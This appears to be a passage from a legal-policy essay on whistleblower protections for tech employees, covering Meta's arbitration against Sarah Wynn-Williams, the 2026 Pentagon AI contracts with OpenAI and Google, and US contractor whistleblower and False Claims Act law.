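Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in 2011 and temporarily took charge of its China policy in January 2017. In *Complaint* (2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams says the company was prepared to give the Chinese government special access to users' data. She quotes an internal document warning that employees would be responsible for responses to data requests that "could lead to death, torture and incarceration". The document also listed leaks as a risk, because staff might reveal "differences in what we say to the public vs what we do". She says that Facebook blocked the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire who had sought asylum in the United States, after the Chinese Communist Party made clear that the company's treatment of him would affect its chances of entering China.

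In a 78-page report to the SEC, she said that Facebook had given China access to user data, removed US-based accounts at China's request, and testified falsely to Congress at least three times. KQED reported that she also accused the company of being willing to shut down political dissent. Her book, *Careless People*, published on 11 March 2025, added allegations of sexual harassment by her manager, Joel Kaplan, who is now Meta's policy chief. On 9 April she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools and had briefed them on artificial intelligence starting in 2015.

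Facebook never opened its social network in mainland China, so she was mostly describing an offer rather than a completed agreement. The offer also concerned a social network, not an AI model. But a private offer to a government to change how a product treats its users, when it contradicts what the company tells the public, is close to Agreement B with a foreign customer.

Meta replied that its interest in China was no secret, that it had dropped the ideas it explored, and that it does not operate its services there. The New York Times had reported in 2016 that Facebook had built a tool to suppress posts in particular places. That supports Meta's description of the book as old news, but people could know that Meta wanted to enter China without knowing what it had offered the government there. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Meta also called the book "divorced from reality" and full of false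 claims.

Wynn-Williams's lawyers write that Meta does not deny the truth of her disclosures, but their claim is hard to reconcile with that statement. They are right that Meta has never sued her for defamation, so it has not had to prove any of her claims false. The lack of a lawsuit doesn't prove the book true, because a company as prominent as Meta would probably also have to show that she knew her claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

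### The severance agreement and the emergency order

Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in August 2017. She says the company was retaliating over the harassment, while Meta says she performed poorly and behaved badly. Two weeks after she was fired, she signed a severance agreement that paid her $780,000, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026).

In return she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about Facebook, its staff, its products or its business affairs. This promise is much broader than defamation law, under which people are not liable for true statements. The agreement made an exception for some good-faith opinions offered in later jobs, if they were not disparaging and used no confidential information. It also required disputes to go to arbitration instead of court.

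Meta asked for an emergency order on 7 March 2025, two days after the publisher, Macmillan, announced the book. Insurance Journal reported that Macmillan attended the hearing and argued that the agreement did not bind it. Wynn-Williams was absent, and the arbitrator thought she had ignored the proceedings, according to Techdirt's *Meta, Apparently, Really Wants Everyone To Read This Book*. She says Meta notified her at a defunct email address, then sent the resulting order to a working one.

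On 12 March, the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ordered her to stop making disparaging comments about Meta, whether or not she believed them true, and to stop promoting the book. She also had to stop distributing it and withdraw her earlier criticisms, as far as she could control this. He found that Meta would probably succeed in its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, according to The Washington Times (2025).

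Gowen did not decide whether anything in the book was false. He also made no final decision on whether the book broke the agreement, since an emergency order only preserves the parties' positions until a full hearing. He had no power over the publisher, Macmillan, because it had not signed the agreement. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* quotes Macmillan's promise to keep supporting the book, which later topped the New York Times bestseller list.

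In arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus further damages and any profits from book sales that it can attribute to the breaches. At that rate, sixteen breaches would cost the former executive more than her severance payment. No arbitrator has awarded these sums.

### Open and closed channels

The former executive could still report to the SEC. The order exempted anything that two sections of the severance agreement allowed, one of which covers claims by government agencies. Even without that exemption, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 would have prevented Meta from using the contract to stop her from reporting a possible securities violation. She also reported Meta to the Justice Department in March 2025.

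She objects that the same section made her give up any money from a claim that an agency brings "on your behalf". She reads this as a ban on whistleblower rewards. The SEC brings cases on the public's behalf, so the clause may not affect its rewards. But an employee without a lawyer would be unlikely to notice the distinction, and might not report as a result.

The order left her only partly free to speak to Congress. When Gowen refused to lift it on 31 March, he suggested that she could not have "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because the legislators might promote the book by repeating what she had told them. Nine days later she testified at a formal Senate hearing. Meta would not tell a reporter whether it would seek penalties for her testimony.

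It would have been risky for Meta to try. Obstructing a congressional inquiry by threats is a federal crime, and a private contract does not excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena. An informal conversation with a senator's aide has weaker protection, though many hearings start with one. An employee who wants to tell Congress about a side agreement is therefore safer having a lawyer arrange a formal committee request before describing the terms.

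The order left Wynn-Williams almost no way to discuss the book publicly. She says she has declined hundreds of invitations to do so, including some from the British and European parliaments. The public could still read her allegations, but she could not answer Meta's criticisms or explain what the documents meant. Meta had promised in the same severance agreement not to disparage her, yet its spokesman publicly accused her of "toxic behavior". The emergency order restrained only her, though she could bring a claim over that remark in the arbitration.

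### The dispute since the order

The two sides paused the arbitration for mediation but did not reach a settlement. In March 2026 Meta asked a second arbitrator, who had taken over the case, to fine her $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order, on top of the damages it was already seeking. The alleged breaches were appearances at British events where she says she talked about subjects such as AI and digital warfare without mentioning Meta or the book. Meta based its claim partly on the fact that other people had referred to the book or held up a copy.

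The arbitrator postponed his decision on the fines. But he said in April that she would probably violate the order by appearing anywhere if she should know that her presence was likely to encourage sales of her book. That reading is very broad, because almost anything a bestselling author does in public might sell some copies.

Wynn-Williams sat in silence through a panel discussion at the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May. According to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026), the festival removed her book from sale for the event. International Business Times' *Meta Legal Threat Forces Facebook Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams into Silence* reports that another panellist, the law professor Tim Wu, called the affair "private censorship", and that Meta replied that this was "an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone". An arbitrator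 did issue the order, but Meta had asked for it and could have stopped enforcing it. Twelve days after the festival, Meta asked for further sanctions over her silent appearance.

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June. Her lawyers argued in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) that the order was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech that no court has found unlawful, and that an arbitrator cannot issue an order that the First Amendment forbids a court to issue. They also relied on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration agreements they signed before the dispute arose. Finally, they cited Facebook's 2018 announcement that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and Meta's 2022 statement to shareholders that it didn't require employment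 agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct.

She lost on 4 September. The judge held that she had waived her challenge to the order by "thoroughly" taking part in the arbitration for over a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). Because the ruling is about her delay, it does not establish that the non-disparagement clause is valid. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October.

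Even if her arguments had succeeded, most of them would be little use to someone whose only complaint was a side agreement, such as an engineer who revealed Agreement B. The 2022 law helps only in disputes related to sexual harassment or assault, and Meta's promises concerned harassment and working conditions.

### When courts refuse to enforce secrecy contracts

American courts enforce most NDAs, but they can refuse on grounds of public policy. Under the usual test, a judge will not enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if the public interest against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in holding people to their agreements.

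The easiest cases involve reports to the government. In the 1990s the drug company Astra USA settled sexual harassment complaints with agreements that stopped employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding Astra to enforce that restriction. The agency could not do its work if employers could buy witnesses' silence, and employees' interest in keeping their settlements did not depend on refusing to talk to investigators.

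Courts have occasionally excused a disclosure to a private person. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company found that an oil well slanted under a neighbour's land. The surveyors told the neighbour, and the well's owners sued them for breaking a promise of confidentiality. An appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped conceal the taking of someone else's oil. The precedent would be useful to an employee who had told the victims of a fraud about it, but it is an old decision under Oklahoma law, and a Californian judge might not follow it.

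The defence also depends on how many files a whistleblower takes. Mary Cafasso, an employee of the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files before she sued over an alleged fraud on the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but held that the exception would not excuse such indiscriminate copying.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, makes it unlawful for a separation agreement to prohibit the disclosure of information about "unlawful acts in the workplace". Wynn-Williams had campaigned for Meta to commit to the Act, and now argues that it makes the clause in her own agreement unenforceable. But she signed in 2017, and new statutes normally do not apply to older contracts.

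She also relies on federal labour law, which protects employees' right to discuss their working conditions, and cites a 2024 ruling against Meta in a National Labor Relations Board case. But the law excludes supervisors. Wynn-Williams was a director, so she has to argue that she had no real authority over her staff. Managers who negotiate a secret contract with a customer would often face the same obstacle, and the contract might not concern their working conditions.

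### The effect of arbitration

An employee can also raise the public-policy defence in arbitration, but has much less chance of getting a mistake corrected. An appeals court can overturn a trial judge for misreading the law, but under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can generally set aside an arbitration award only for serious defects such as corruption, bias, unfair procedure or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties cannot add to this list by contract.

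Courts can also refuse to enforce an award that requires somebody to violate an explicit and well-established public policy. The Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. It would probably cover an order against telling the FTC about a crime, but probably not an order against giving interviews about a lawful contract.

Arbitration is also usually private, which suits a company enforcing an NDA. A public lawsuit over Agreement B might require the company to describe the agreement it wants to keep secret. Judges can seal documents, but they normally need a reason, and reporters can challenge the sealing. Meta chose to publish the order against Wynn-Williams, so her case is unusually visible.

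Whistleblower laws that ban forced arbitration may not solve this problem. The bans in Sarbanes-Oxley and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act mainly cover employees' retaliation claims. When a company brings a contract claim against a former employee, it can argue that this is a different kind of dispute and still belongs in arbitration. The employee could answer that the company's claim is itself retaliation, but Wynn-Williams's defeat suggests that they should take that argument to court immediately.

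### Trade secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they confidentially report suspected violations of law to officials or lawyers.

Most engineers cannot tell whether a contract is illegal, so it helps that the immunity covers disclosures to lawyers. An engineer can show the contract to a lawyer before deciding whether to approach the government. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, and a whistleblower who sues for retaliation may use the secret in the case on similar terms.

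Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee under the federal act, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

Claiming the immunity does not always get a lawsuit dismissed at the start. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked section 1833(b), but the judge let the case continue because the employee had not yet established what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. Employees who record what they took and why are therefore better placed to claim the immunity.

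The immunity also applies only to trade secret claims, so a company may still sue an employee for breaching an NDA, and the employee would have to rely on public policy as a defense. The immunity could have protected Wynn-Williams for including any trade secrets in her SEC report, but not for publishing the same facts in her book.

### The case for enforcement

Companies have legitimate reasons to want these contracts enforced. Meta paid Wynn-Williams a large sum partly for her promise, and she could have refused the money and kept her right to speak. If courts regularly released people from such promises, companies would offer smaller settlements or settle fewer claims. That would hurt some employees who have strong claims but would rather have the money and their privacy than a trial.

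She answers that she signed under duress because she was managing complications from a life-threatening birth, needed health insurance, and was waiting for Facebook to repay more than $300,000 in business expenses. If this is accurate, her choice was much less free than Meta suggests. But many people sign severance agreements under financial pressure, and very few of those agreements would be enforceable if courts treated all such pressure as duress.

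NDAs also protect people outside the dispute. A hospital that buys a special version of a model may have to reveal how its systems work, and it needs to trust the developer's staff to keep that information confidential. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted the general value of keeping promises of confidentiality. It held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it.

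These arguments are better reasons for a contract that protects particular secrets than for one that forbids all criticism. A hospital's security details are sensitive no matter who discloses them, but Meta's clause covers true statements that are already public. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, objects to companies using non-disparagement clauses to suppress information. The objection is persuasive when the public has a strong interest in the facts, because the public did not agree to the contract and received none of the money. It is weaker for gossip about a former colleague, and a sensible law would limit the clauses according to subject instead of banning them altogether.

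### Agreements A and B under a secrecy contract

An employee who knows about Agreement A is well protected if they report it to the right recipient. Because they suspect consumer deception, section 1833(b) lets them show the contract to a lawyer and then give it in confidence to the FTC. If the developer sued over the NDA, a court would have strong grounds to refuse to enforce it, since the retailer and the developer have no legitimate interest in hiding a fraud from the agency that polices it.

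An employee who tells a newspaper instead loses most of the protection. They could cite *Lachman* and argue that shoppers are entitled to know who is deceiving them. The developer would reply that the FTC could have stopped the deception without anyone publishing the developer's prices, and a court or arbitrator might well agree.

Agreement B is a much harder case because the employee may have no violation to report. Without a suspected violation, section 1833(b) does not apply even to a confidential conversation with a lawyer, although lawyers have their own duty to keep such conversations secret. The public-policy defence is weak for the same reason. The employee could argue that citizens have an interest in knowing how their government uses AI, but the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on access to government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.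 Because the Act supports both disclosure and secrecy, a judge would not find a clear policy in favour of disclosure.

The pending federal bill would override the NDA only if the employee reasonably believed that Agreement B involved an AI violation or security vulnerability. The EU's release from liability also requires a breach of EU law. An ordinary NDA would still let the employee criticise secret exceptions in general terms. But if they had also signed a clause like Meta's, they could owe $50,000 each time they criticised their former employer, even for refusing to rule out such exceptions.

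## The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Google

Agreement B, which requires a developer to loosen a model's refusals when an agency asks, closely resembles a real agreement. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, and reportedly promised to adjust the models' safety filters at the government's request. The public knows about that promise because somebody told The Information. The whistleblower laws that Congress passed specifically for federal contractors' staff would probably not have protected that person.

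Google's deal grew out of contracts that the Pentagon signed in 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Besides supplying software, the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, forecast risks and join simulated crises. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move the tools onto its classified networks and use them for "all lawful purposes".

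### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic would not accept those terms unless the contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A promise to obey the law does not rule out either, because an agency can legally buy Americans' personal data from brokers and use a model to turn it into profiles, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons.

*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Pentagon offered to include some of Anthropic's proposed wording, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside when it wanted to. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) notes that this label normally applies to companies linked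 to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

Because this quarrel took place in public, reporters and employees knew which clauses to ask about when other companies signed.

### The excerpts OpenAI published

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the move against Anthropic. The next day it published a few paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI said the deal protected three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

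The excerpts are weaker than the red lines. They allow the Pentagon to use the system for any lawful purpose. They bar it from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies later. The published text best supports this claim for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. It cites surveillance statutes by the year Congress passed them, which would not obviously exclude later amendments.

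OpenAI put more weight on technical control. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, and involve staff with security clearances. It also said it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off".

After critics objected that the terms left room for domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March. Under this wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The limit covers data bought from brokers, which addresses the most obvious gap, but the word "intentionally" leaves it open to dispute whether Americans whose data the system collects incidentally are protected. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI and the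 Pentagon had not yet formally signed the new language.

### "Minimal refusal rates" and the Microsoft route

Six months later, documents from the lawsuit cast doubt on whether OpenAI had described the whole deal. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of the contract required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

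OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon's account has changed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, and days after that said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out its appearing in an earlier one.

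A clerical mistake is plausible, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that it would be embarrassing if it were false. But the Pentagon had not produced the correct document when The Intercept published its report in September. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted all the text under it. An OpenAI employee who had read the signed contract could settle the question.

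OpenAI staff had exposed an earlier gap between the company's published rules and the military's use of its models. Wired reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's usage policy still banned military use. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* says that Microsoft had a licence to sell the technology and a contract with the Pentagon, and that its service did not follow OpenAI's policy. OpenAI dropped the ban in 2024.

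The arrangement may not have broken any rules, since OpenAI's policy applied to OpenAI's own customers. But someone who read the policy in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon was not using the company's models. A developer can create an exception to its published rules by licensing a model to a partner with different rules, without signing a contract with the customer who benefits.

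### Google's amendment

Google signed in late April, amending an existing $200 million contract under which the Pentagon already used Gemini on unclassified systems. According to the terms leaked to The Information, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". On autonomous weapons and mass surveillance at home, the parties agree that the system "should not" serve either purpose unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) adds that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

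In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explained that "should not" in the contract creates no obligation that Google could enforce, whereas "shall not" would. Bullock also thought Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked lawful activity by the Pentagon, which can include some domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting.

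Bullock considered OpenAI's terms stricter because they seemed to guarantee some limits on surveillance and did not appear to require OpenAI to change the filters. But in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI had published only a small portion of its contract, so other clauses might undermine those assurances. Outsiders are therefore comparing leaked terms with excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish.

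Google's duty to adjust its filters is nearly identical to the obligation in Agreement B. The deal's secrecy determines whether it is closer to Agreement C. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) cites The Information as saying that the full details are classified, but the public does not know whether the filter clause is classified.

### How the terms became public

More than 580 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shortly before the deal became public. They asked him to refuse all classified work, because Google could not see how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet. Signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that about a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The letter later gathered around a thousand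 signatures. The employees were opposing a deal they expected, so they disclosed none of its terms.

The terms came from The Information's source. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report at first. Google then confirmed the agreement, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who said it covered "all lawful use". Google's public statement also repeated the phrase about appropriate human oversight, which makes the leaked wording more credible. The evidence for the filter clause is weaker because it still comes mainly from The Information's report.

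Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, condemned the deal on social media. He wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto uses and had committed to modify its filters. Turner had no advance knowledge of the signing, though many readers might have taken his post as confirmation from an insider. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he found out at 11:45 pm through a group chat and that Google never announced the deal internally.

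Turner had spent months trying to stop Google from signing the agreement through internal channels, and says he avoided talking to journalists, even off the record. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues and never sent him a verdict. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign.

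Turner left in June. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he repeated his account to the New York City Council under subpoena in October. That month two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, also resigned over military work. Liguori spoke to the BBC despite contractual restrictions and said colleagues were afraid to speak, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Turner's experience suggests a different problem, because his managers let him speak and then signed the agreement without answering him.

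### The case for the agreements

Google says that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. It can also point to an internal ethics review that had some effect. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, officially for lack of resources but after the review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. Such a review can stop a project with an obvious purpose, but reviewers have much less to examine when the customer may use a general model for any lawful purpose without disclosing what it is.

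The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Gemini was saving thousands of hours every week, and that the military should not rely on a single supplier. Hegseth argued on principle that technology companies' ideology must not hold soldiers hostage. Elected governments and their laws normally decide how an army fights, and a company that can switch off a weapon during a war has a power that voters did not give it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who distrusts the deals, told The Intercept that she also worries about companies making such decisions.

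That is a good argument against a corporate veto, but it doesn't justify secrecy about the filter clause. Voters and legislators cannot judge whether surveillance law is adequate if they don't know what the government has asked a model to stop refusing. Some operational details do need secrecy, since an adversary who knew exactly which requests a military model refused could plan around them. But an adversary would learn very little from knowing that a duty to adjust filters exists.

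OpenAI argues that the military needs strong models and that its own safeguards are better than a usage policy alone. It says it also wanted to calm relations between the government and AI companies, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. If OpenAI's description of the contract is complete, the company kept control of its filters, and the contract is a poor match for Agreement B.

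### The laws for contractors' staff

An employee who wanted to report one of these agreements would start with 10 U.S.C. 4701, which protects employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors and subcontractors. A nearly identical law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contracts with civilian agencies, such as the tax authority or the immigration service.

Both laws protect an employee who discloses what they reasonably believe is evidence of gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a gross waste of federal money, or an abuse of authority or violation of a law or regulation related to a federal contract. The same protection covers disclosing evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is broken. Protection does not depend on the employee's role, so Google's sales staff would have the same rights as its safety researchers.

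The employee can report to a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, or the agency staff who manage the contract. The employee can also report to the Justice Department, another law enforcement agency, a court or a grand jury. Inside the company, the report must go to a manager or other employee responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. Hassabis would probably count, but a discussion channel open to all of DeepMind, where Turner posted many of his warnings, probably would not.

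Under these laws, a contractor may not retaliate even if an agency official asks it to, unless the official has the authority to give a binding order and does so. This rule is especially useful for side agreements with governments. If a Pentagon official called Google and suggested that an engineer who had gone to Congress should leave the project, for example, Google could not use that call as a defence.

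An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The head of the agency then decides whether to order the contractor to reinstate and compensate them. For the Pentagon deals, this means the customer rules first on a dispute about its own contract. If the agency refuses or takes more than 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employment contract cannot waive these rights, but in 2020 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that an employer can still send a claim under section 4712 to arbitration.

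Two gaps could affect AI companies in particular. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most procurement rules. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, so the company could dispute whether the section applies, although an engineer could argue that an agreement to deliver prototypes for money is a contract in the ordinary sense. The section also excludes disclosures by intelligence agencies' contractors about those agencies' activities. If OpenAI signed a separate agreement with the NSA, staff who learned of a problem through that work would have to rely on the rules for intelligence contractors.

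### Why Google's terms fit none of the categories

Suppose the filter clause is unclassified, and a Google engineer who has read it describes it to a senator. The senator is a permitted recipient, but the clause is not evidence of any of the listed kinds of wrongdoing.

Like Agreement B, Google's agreement probably breaks no law, even if it goes against earlier promises by Google or DeepMind. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* recounts Hassabis's claim that DeepMind's founders obtained a term in the 2014 sale to Google that barred military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking a private contract or a public pledge may be dishonourable, but it is not a violation of a law related to the Pentagon's contract.

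Gross waste and gross mismanagement don't fit either. Courts and tribunals generally treat mismanagement as gross only when it creates a substantial risk of serious harm to the agency's ability to do its job, and a policy disagreement is not enough. The Pentagon would say that a model that refuses fewer requests does the job better.

Congress defined "abuse of authority" as an arbitrary exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or the successful performance of the contract. An official who asks Google to relax a filter for a military purpose is acting consistently with both, so the definition offers little to an employee who objects to the agency's aim itself. It could have helped an Anthropic employee who gave Congress evidence in February that officials were threatening the company to force it to change its terms. A judge later found that the supply-chain designation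 was illegal retaliation, so that employee could also have reported a violation of law.

The engineer would have the best chance by reporting a danger to public safety. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that this created "huge risks", but that is too general. An engineer who had tested Gemini with a filter removed and found that it often mistook ambulances for military vehicles would have something specific to report, particularly if the Pentagon had asked for the removal. The company might argue that "public" safety does not include people in a foreign war zone, and the statute does not specify whether it does.

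Most engineers will never have such evidence, because Google cannot see what the military does on its classified networks. The networks' isolation, which worried the employees who wrote to Pichai, also weakens those employees' legal protection. They can know that a clause allows dangerous uses but be unable to show that any such use is happening or likely.

State law does not fill the gap, because California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of legal violations, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

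### The False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, companies that knowingly obtain government money by deception can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person may sue on the government's behalf by filing a complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the company while the Justice Department investigates. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and usually 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. The award could be very large on a contract worth up to $200 million.

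The Act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents for lawful acts in pursuing such a case or trying to stop a violation. Those who face retaliation have three years to sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Because the Act covers efforts to stop a violation, an employee who reports a suspected fraud to a manager can be protected without filing a lawsuit.

But the government must be the victim of the deception. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency pays a contractor that it knows has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The Pentagon knows about Google's filter clause and wanted it, so Google has not deceived the government, though it may have hidden the clause from its own staff and the public.

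The Act would be useful if a developer deceived the Pentagon about what it was delivering. For example, OpenAI has said that researchers with security clearances will help oversee its military deployment. If the contract required this and OpenAI billed for the work without assigning anyone, an employee could report a false claim. The Act could well apply to Agreement D too, because a developer that sold the government a model which secretly served an investor would be hiding something any agency would want to know before paying.

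### False statements about a lawful deal

An employee who knows that a company has lied about a lawful contract may be better protected than one who objects to the contract's terms. OpenAI has publicly said that it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms and that it has never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. An employee who had seen a signed contract that contradicted this could report the contradiction to the SEC as a possible deception of investors. The Dodd-Frank Act would protect that report even though OpenAI is private.

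The difficulty would again be showing that the statement mattered to investors. On the day it reached its Pentagon deal, OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion. Investors who had already committed their money could not have relied on a statement OpenAI published the next day, but later buyers of its shares might have. The boycotts and staff protests that followed the deal also give an employee some reason to believe that investors would care whether OpenAI had described the deal truthfully.

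Google's Pentagon agreement conflicts less with its public statements than OpenAI's does. Google had already deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and its public statement about the deal resembles the leaked wording.

### Telling the press

The person who told The Information about Google's terms informed the public far faster than a complaint to an inspector general would have. However, neither contractor law lists journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures, and giving a reporter a contract is not normally a step in a False Claims Act case. An employee who took evidence of even serious fraud only to a newspaper would therefore not be clearly protected. If Google identified the source, it could dismiss them and sue for breach of an NDA. The source could also face prosecution if the terms are classified.

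Congress had reasons to leave the press out. An inspector general can demand the whole contract, keep commercial secrets confidential and check whether an employee has misunderstood a clause, while a newspaper may publish a mistake that damages an innocent company. These reasons are stronger for a suspected fraud, which officials can punish, than for a lawful agreement that the officials requested. An inspector general who received Google's filter clause might correctly find no misconduct and close the case.

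The employees who signed the letter to Pichai avoided this problem by criticising a possible deal without revealing confidential terms. But the contractor laws would have given them little protection either, because those laws cover people who disclose evidence of wrongdoing, not people who express opinions about a customer. Federal labour law might help if staff tied their objections to their own working conditions, for example by asking not to be assigned to weapons work.

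Employees can lawfully publicize unclassified terms through Congress. An employee with evidence that section 4701 covers can give it to a senator, who can read it aloud in the chamber without risk of being sued. An engineer who knows only that Google will relax its filters on request can tell the same senator, but would probably have no claim under the contractor laws if Google fired them for it.

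## AT&T's secret room and the rules for classified disclosures

In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company was secretly copying internet traffic for the National Security Agency (NSA). Klein had no security clearance and had signed no secrecy agreement with the government. A cleared engineer who learned of Agreement C would have signed one and would face stricter rules. If a side agreement is classified, even a senator may be the wrong person to tell, and an employee who tells the wrong person may go to prison.

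### What Klein saw

Klein first heard of the NSA's interest when his manager told him the agency was coming to interview a colleague for a "special job", according to *NSA Interviews AT&T Employees For A "Special Job" at AT&T* from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In 2003 AT&T moved Klein to its Folsom Street building in San Francisco, where he maintained the links between the company's network and the rest of the internet.

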